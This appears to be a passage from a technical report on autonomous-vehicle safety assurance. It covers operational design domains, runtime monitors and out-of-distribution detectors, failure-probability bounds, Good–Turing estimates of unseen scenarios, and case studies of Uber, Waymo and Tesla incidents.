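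Decision trees are a natural choice because people can read the resulting rules. A tree for the shuttle might raise an alarm if the rain sensor reads above 4 mm/h and the camera is at its longest exposure. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, uses such trees in a variation of Torfah and colleagues' framework, aiming to raise an alarm before the violation occurs. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn monitors for systems with several learned controllers, so that the response can depend on the context.

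A learned monitor has its own training data and is also exposed to distribution shift. Christensen and colleagues therefore leave neural detectors out of their comparison, arguing that such a detector would need a separate safety argument, including another ODD.

### Measurable attributes and detection delay

Some attributes are easy to monitor, such as the shuttle's speed, its position on the map and the time of day. The shuttle can calculate the angle of the sun from its position and the time. Rain and light need sensors, and visibility in fog usually has to be estimated. Road friction is hard to measure until the vehicle brakes or turns. The clarity of lane markings is even harder to monitor if the shuttle checks it with the same camera it uses to follow them, because one fault can then disable both the lane-following component and its monitor.

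Measurement error reduces the usable domain. If the rain limit is 5 mm/h and the sensor can be wrong by 1 mm/h, the shuttle has to stop at a reading of 4 mm/h to be sure of staying within the limit. It will then sometimes stop in rain of only 3 mm/h.

The monitor also needs time to gather evidence. The detector in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* shows why. For each new input it computes a value M that is larger when recent inputs look less like the training data, and keeps a running total

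Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ₋₁ − δ).

The constant δ keeps the total near zero in normal operation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose δ is 1, τ is 20, and the shuttle processes ten images a second. If M jumps to 3, the total grows by 2 per image and the alarm comes after 11 images, or 1.1 seconds. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers 9 m in that time. If M rises only to 1.5, the alarm takes 4.1 seconds and the shuttle covers 34 m before it begins to brake. A lower threshold would shorten both delays but cause more false alarms.

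### Unfamiliar inputs inside the domain

A membership check compares the current conditions with the ODD. An out-of-distribution detector, like the one with the running total, compares inputs with the training data. The two can disagree, and the component can also be wrong when neither raises an alarm.

| Situation for the shuttle | Inside the ODD? | Similar to the training data? | Possible way to notice |
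| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A street just across the border in Norway | No | Yes | Position on the map |
| Grease on the camera housing | Yes | No | Out-of-distribution detector |
| Falling snow | No | No | Either of these, or a weather sensor |
| A pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, whom the detector misses | Yes | Yes | A second sensor |

Many failures can fall in the last row. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) note that 99% accuracy is hard to exceed with most machine learning models, and at that level one prediction in 100 is wrong on average. Even a perfect check of ODD membership would not catch errors that occur inside the ODD.

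*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) similarly argues that out-of-distribution detectors used as monitors should be judged by how many wrong predictions they discard, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. In its experiments, a monitor could be very good at spotting unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on this ability didn't show which was best at catching errors. For example, a monitor might flag 99% of snowy images and still miss every error the model makes on half-hidden pedestrians.

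Cheng (2023) lists several ways to look for errors directly. A system can compare redundant components, check outputs against physical laws, or check them for consistency over time, since a pedestrian shouldn't vanish for one frame and then return. These three methods work for any software. A fourth, specific to neural networks, examines the network's internal decision process. These methods complement the membership check because they can catch a wrong output under permitted conditions.

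### A bound on overall failure

Let F be a failure during a trip. A trip can fail while the vehicle is inside its domain, while it is outside and the monitor hasn't noticed, or after the monitor has noticed. If the vehicle always reaches a safe stop after a timely alarm, failures of the last kind don't occur, and

P(F) ≤ P(F inside the domain) + P(outside and undetected).

The second term counts every undetected exit from the domain as a failure, which is pessimistic but requires no knowledge of how the component behaves outside the domain. If the safe stop can fail, the bound needs a third term for that.

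The same reasoning applies to each pedestrian the detector meets. Without a monitor, the four-condition detector's bound rose from 6% to 6.94% if it met 1% of pedestrians outside its domain and missed them all. If a monitor stops the vehicle in time for 90% of those encounters, the remaining misses outside the domain involve 0.1% of all pedestrians, and the bound is 6.1%. With the estimated winter mix and a radius of 0.10, the bound would be 2.38% + 0.1% = 2.48%. The monitor does not change the 2.38%, which still depends on the radius.

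The second term should include detection delay. If rain exceeds the shuttle's limit once every ten hours and the shuttle takes a minute to detect this and stop, it spends about 0.17% of its operating time outside the domain without protection, even though the monitor detects every exit.

A stricter target requires a lot of evidence that the monitor works. Suppose a vehicle may fail on at most one trip in 100,000, and the developer allots half of these failures to undetected exits from the domain. If the vehicle leaves its domain on 1% of trips, the monitor may miss at most one exit in 2,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 independent exits, all detected in time. The tested exits must also resemble those that occur in operation, so the monitor's miss rate, too, has to be measured against a reference distribution.

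A developer can remove the second term by defining the domain as whatever the monitor accepts, which makes an undetected exit impossible by definition. But the first term then includes every case in which the monitor accepts conditions it should have rejected, so the developer has to test the component on those conditions too.

### Is a fitted domain circular?

To fit a contract, the developer must first guess which states the aircraft can reach, and the contract is then used to prove which states it can reach. Li and colleagues say a crude guess is enough at first. For instance, a developer might sample states up to 200 m from the planned path and then prove that the aircraft stays within 20 m of it. The proof isn't circular, provided the estimates conform to the contract, because it proceeds one step at a time. The aircraft starts within the sampled region, so its estimate conforms, so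 its next state is also within the region, and so on.

A more serious complaint is that a developer can always get a proof by removing enough conditions, though DAREPC doesn't quite allow this, because it must keep the nominal condition and can return a counterexample. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the algorithm found starting states from which the aircraft couldn't land safely. All 30 simulated landings from those states failed.

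When the algorithm does succeed, it produces a restriction that others can test. New simulations or tests on real runways could show that "safe in these light settings" is false. An operator can also enforce the restriction, for example by not landing towards a low sun on a bright day. A developer who removes rainy nights from an ODD after bad results is restricting the domain in the same way, which ISO 21448 explicitly allows.

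The objection is much stronger if the developer uses the same test data to select the domain and to measure its performance. Suppose an ODD has 100 bins, the component fails 10% of the time in every one, and the developer runs ten tests in each. About 35 bins will pass all ten tests by luck. A domain made of these 35 bins will have passed all 350 of its tests, but its true failure rate is still 10%. Another 350 tests in the same bins would produce about 35 failures and reveal the mistake.

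Li and colleagues measure conformance on the same samples they used to fit the contract, so their figures have a mild form of this problem. Hoeffding's inequality strictly applies only to a contract chosen before the samples were drawn. The difference is probably small with tens of thousands of samples and a simple regression, and measuring conformance on fresh samples would show whether it is. The simulated flights are a partial check.

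The fitted domain also excludes some conditions that the aircraft could have handled, since two of the ten landings simulated in the removed light settings were safe.

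## Which conditions inside a declared domain stay unmodeled?

An ODD always permits some conditions that its developer never described or tested, and automated cars have failed in several of them. Developers can use a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate to estimate how often a fleet will meet new types of scenario, provided the environment stays the same and someone can tell the types apart. Even a low estimated rate can be many times higher than a strict safety target allows, unless the developer can show that most unfamiliar scenarios do no harm.

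Unmodeled conditions, some of which ISO 21448 would class as unknown scenarios, have four sources:

- Attributes nobody listed. The shuttle's ODD has no entry for grease on the camera housing, so its effect ends up in the residual shift.
- Combinations of listed attributes. A developer may have tested rain and low sun separately, but never a wet road that reflects a low sun.
- Changes over time in things the ODD treats as fixed. The ODD permits a certain street, and then roadworks move its lanes.
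- Events that strike many vehicles at once. A power cut turns off every traffic light in a district, and all the shuttles there need help in the same hour.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the limits Uber had set for tests in the area. Tests could run at up to 45 mph, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow, and the system could be switched on only along mapped routes. Uber set no limit on lighting. The car was traveling at about 45 mph on a mapped route, and the road was dry with working street lights, so the conditions of the crash were within the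 declared domain.

None of these limits concerned where pedestrians might cross. The software predicted each object's path partly from a typical goal for its class, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. Investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The crash is therefore mainly an example of the first source, an attribute nobody listed.

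The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and predicted that she would stay where she was.

The system detected the object early enough to stop. It could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car stops from 45 mph in about 42 m, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. Uber had also added a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, so the system had to recognize the danger about 3.1 seconds before impact. At that point, it was still switching its classification between vehicle and unknown object. Once the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits, the system was designed to give a warning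 and slow down gradually rather than brake fully.

The crash involved failures of perception, prediction and planning, but NTSB names an operational failure as the probable cause. The person in the driver's seat was looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. NTSB lists Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk among the contributing causes. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes.

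### Flooded roads and glare

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, its cars might slow but not stop when deep water was combined with a faster road. Perception worked in this case, but planning failed because the design seems to have treated slowing down as a sufficient response.

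Waymo's approved scope of operation had allowed driving on such roads when flooding was likely. As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed that scope for all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to exclude the highest-risk times and places. This is the same step as removing rainy nights from an ODD after bad test results, except that the bad result came from a public road.

Glare, which caused the low-sun failures in the simulated landings, is another combination. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance system FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto reports that six more crashes may be related, and that the regulator's concerns include dust as well as glare. Many ODDs would not list dust as an attribute.

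When Tesla moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone, it introduced a system for detecting degraded cameras. FSD could keep running in poor visibility until this system raised an alarm, so in practice the alarm set the limit of the permitted domain. The design assumed that the system would detect the problem in time to warn the driver. If the regulator's concerns are right, there were two perception failures, since the cameras lost view of the road and the software didn't detect the loss. The case is still open, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, requests more data from Tesla as part of an engineering analysis, which must come before any recall.

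### Closed freeway lanes

An ODD that permits a freeway tends to treat its layout as fixed. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system may have failed to recognize the zone (a perception failure), given too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a planning failure), or both.

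The domain permitted freeways, and the design relied on the car to detect when part of a freeway was closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The remedy also included better advance information about planned construction, which doesn't depend on the car's perception.

It didn't end the problem. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* cites later filings that report eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed its scope of operation on 6 November, but three more cars entered a closed area on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and that the company stopped using freeways throughout the US. According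 to Waymo, none of these closed-lane events caused a collision or injury.

The three entries on 9 November show how hard it is to exclude a changing condition by declaration. An operator can enforce an ODD that excludes closed lanes only if it knows about every closure or its cars can recognize one on arrival.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so their operating domain evidently allowed dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

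Waymo had introduced these confirmations during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The design assumed that an answer would usually come promptly. Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, explains that requests began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 pm and that the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. (An account of a city hearing by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives the figure as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars.)

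*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The agency identified 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

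A simple queue explains why the assumption failed so suddenly. Suppose ten remote employees each answer two requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, delays are short. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes 7.5 minutes to reach the front. This can happen even if the cars recognize dark signals as well as before.

A condition mix doesn't show when conditions occur. If 0.1% of a fleet's junction crossings in a year are at dark signals, the mix is the same whether those crossings are spread evenly over the year or all fall on one afternoon. The stopped cars also aren't independent of each other. A comment by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first. This is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

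The failure was operational. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which resembles a UL 4600 performance indicator. It has also added a way to notify its cars that a whole region has lost power.

### What the vehicles detected

Two more recalls concern hazards that the cars detected correctly at first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The other recall followed a collision in May 2026. According to Tiền Phong, a car obeyed a police officer's signal to stop, but then passing traffic hid the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle.

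| Event | Did the system detect the hazard? | Where the failure lay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe crash | Yes, but it misclassified the pedestrian | Perception, prediction, planning and operations |
| FSD in poor visibility | Apparently not, or too late (under investigation) | Perception |
| School buses | Yes | Planning |
| Power cut | Yes | Operations |
| Flooded road | Yes | Planning |
| Freeway construction | Not always | Perception, planning or both |
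| Police officer | Yes, until traffic hid him | Memory of an earlier signal |

In most of these events the sensors picked up the hazard, so an ambiguity radius for camera images or detector errors would have left out much of what went wrong. The police officer incident and the Tempe crash also depended on the order of events, because the software lost information it had already had. A condition defined as a single setting of the ODD's attributes can't represent that order.

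### Hidden subgroups

A low average error in one declared condition can hide a group of cases with a very high error. The four-condition detector misses 2% of pedestrians on dry nights. Suppose 2% of all pedestrians on dry nights are pushing a bicycle, and the detector misses half of them. This group then accounts for half of all the misses, and the detector misses only about 1% of the other pedestrians.

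If the vehicle moves to a route beside a cycle path, where 10% of pedestrians are pushing bicycles, its miss rate on dry nights rises to 5.9%. The declared condition is still "dry night", so the condition mix hasn't changed. The worst-condition risk of 6% is also no longer an upper limit, because the same change of route could push the miss rate above 6% on a rainy night.

Real systems have subgroups like this. The Tempe crash happened on an ordinary dry, lit road, but the software had no goal for the kind of pedestrian involved. Waymo's flooding defect was limited to faster roads, and the low-sun failures in the simulated landings were limited to a narrow band of angles. These examples show that such subgroups can matter, but not how common they are in a typical test set.

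Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on runway detection for landing aircraft. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they put inputs on which the model itself performs badly in a separate category. They consider these inputs far harder to find than ODD violations, especially when the images are inside the ODD and resemble the training data. They also note that ODD boundaries drawn for the whole system don't always match the boundaries that matter to a learned component.

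Looking at the detector's failures can reveal an unmodeled condition. In a test of 1,000 pedestrians on dry nights, the detector would miss about 20, and about ten of those would be pushing bicycles. Someone who looked through the 20 images would probably notice the pattern, even though the ODD has no attribute for bicycles. A test of 100 pedestrians would produce only about two misses, too few to show a pattern.

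### Estimating how much is still unseen

Types of scenario that have never appeared in the records can't be counted, but their total share of operation can be estimated. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types that have appeared exactly once. If there are N₁ of these in n independent observations, the estimated share of all unseen types together is

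N₁/n.

With 50 such types in 100,000 observations, the estimate is 0.05%.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 100,000 observations at random. Its type is missing from the remaining 99,999 only if it was one of the 50 whose type appeared once, which has a probability of 0.05%. Because the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the fleet's next observation has about the same chance of belonging to an unseen type.

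The estimate has a margin of error. If N₂ types appeared exactly twice, the standard error is approximately √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n. With 20 such types it is 0.0095%, and the 95% upper limit on the unseen share is about 0.066%. This approximation needs a reasonably large number of rare types. A more cautious bound holds with confidence 1 − δ for any distribution of types:

unseen share ≤ N₁/n + (1 + √2) · √(ln(2/δ)/n).

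At 95% confidence it gives 1.5%, which is 30 times the estimate.

Splitting the data gives a better limit without the approximation. Suppose the developer lists every type in the first 50,000 observations, and 40 of the next 50,000 belong to types that aren't on the list. A binomial calculation then gives 95% confidence that types missing from the list make up at most 0.10% of operation. Adding the types from the second half to the list can only reduce this share.

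All these figures depend on what counts as a type. Yildiz and colleagues use a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict, such as loss of traction, drawn up to study human drivers. No more than 95 types can appear exactly once, so with 100,000 observations the estimated unseen share can't exceed 0.095%. If the developer instead distinguishes all 9.8 million combinations of ten five-valued attributes, and they are equally common, about 99% of operation still falls in unseen combinations after 100,000 observations. Broad types make the unseen share look small, but they can hide more subgroups. Ideally, each type would be narrow enough that the failure probability is about the same throughout it.

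The method also can't count differences that nobody records. A rainy street seen through a greasy lens belongs to the same type as one seen through a clean lens, so the grease adds nothing to the estimate. Good–Turing estimation therefore works best for unseen combinations of attributes that the developer already records.

The estimate applies only to further observations from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover changes in the environment. Records from city streets contain no information about closed freeway lanes, and a million more observations from the same streets wouldn't help.

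Events that affect many vehicles at once violate the assumption of independence. A fleet might have no records of dark signals before its first large power cut and 7,000 afterwards. The type goes from absent to common without appearing exactly once, so it never contributes to N₁. The developer could count days instead of junction crossings. If five kinds of citywide disruption each occurred on exactly one day in a year, the estimated chance of a new kind on a given day would be 5/365, or 1.4%. Days can also be dependent, as in a long storm.

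### A target of one failure per million scenarios

An unseen share of 0.05% means that 500 of every million scenarios belong to types the fleet has never met. If the vehicle failed in all of them, the failure rate would be 500 times a target of one per million. To meet the target, the vehicle can fail in at most one of every 500 unfamiliar scenarios, even if it never fails in familiar ones. If half the allowed failures are reserved for familiar scenarios, the limit is one in 1,000. If the unseen share is 0.10%, its upper limit, these fractions halve to one in 1,000 and one in 2,000.

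Demonstrating this from the fleet's own experience would be slow. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one unfamiliar scenario in 500 ends in failure takes about 1,500 unfamiliar scenarios without a failure. If 0.05% of scenarios are unfamiliar, the fleet would meet that many in about 3 million scenarios. But 3 million scenarios without a failure would directly support the target of one failure per million, without classifying any of them. The fleet would need even more than 3 million to meet 1,500 unfamiliar ones, since each type is unfamiliar only once and new types become rarer as the fleet gains experience.

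Extending the list of types until the remainder is negligible takes even more data. For the estimate to fall to one per million, at most one type can have appeared exactly once in a million observations, or at most ten in 10 million. The developer therefore needs other evidence that unfamiliar scenarios are mostly harmless, such as staged tests of scenarios the engineers haven't seen in advance.

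### Rare events that add up

Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, has argued that unusual events may each be too rare to matter but together account for most of the risk. If so, finding and fixing them one at a time would make little difference, because many more would always remain.

Two hypothetical fleets each have ten failures per million scenarios. The first fleet's failures come from ten types of event, each occurring once per million scenarios. The second fleet's come from 100,000 types, each occurring once per 10 billion. Each developer runs 3 million scenarios and completely fixes every problem it finds.

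| | First fleet | Second fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of event that cause failures | 10 | 100,000 |
| Failures expected in 3 million scenarios | 30 | 30 |
| Types likely to be found | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
| Failures per million after the fixes | About 0.5 | About 9.997 |

The first developer has removed 95% of the risk and the second 0.03%. The count of 30 failures assumes the fixes come at the end. The argument also qualifies Zhao and colleagues' point about 5,000-year faults. Fixing one such fault does little for safety, but a thousand of them would together cause a failure every five years.

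Koopman's argument doesn't establish that real fleets resemble the second one. Applying Good–Turing estimation to a fleet's failures can help a developer tell which one it resembles. In the first fleet, only one or two of the 30 failures would be the only example of their type, so the estimated share of failures from unseen types is about 5%. In the second, nearly all 30 would be, so the estimate would be close to 100%. Waymo's incidents with school buses and closed lanes recurred many times, so at least some of its failures resemble those in the first fleet. But common failures are also the most likely to lead to a recall.

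One reply to Koopman is that fleet data already include rare events. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's claim that its vehicles have 91% fewer serious-injury incidents than human drivers, and the company cites over 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. Those miles expose the vehicles to unlisted attributes and unusual combinations as often as they naturally occur. If such events had together caused many serious injuries, the injury count would include them even if no one had listed the events. This is a good reply for crashes under past conditions, although the comparison is the company's own.

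A fleet's crash record is weaker evidence about events that haven't happened yet than about those that have. If a kind of disaster has never occurred in 100 million independent miles, its rate could still be as high as three per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, and one such disaster could involve hundreds of cars. Crash statistics also leave out harms such as a delayed ambulance. The record also partly reflects software, roads and cities that have since changed.

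Another reply is that unfamiliar scenarios are mostly harmless if the vehicle responds cautiously, by slowing down, stopping or asking for help. The power cut partly supports this, since nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves. In its filing, Waymo argues that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the state's rulemaking needs to address. SFMTA disagrees and wants mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, because systemwide risk grows with the number of vehicles. Koopman likewise says in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that it is a problem if thousands of robotaxis stop.

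The vehicle must also detect that something is wrong before it can respond cautiously, which the cars in the freeway construction zones didn't always do. With an unseen share of 0.05%, a fallback that prevented failure in 99% of unfamiliar scenarios would still leave five failures per million, or five times the target.
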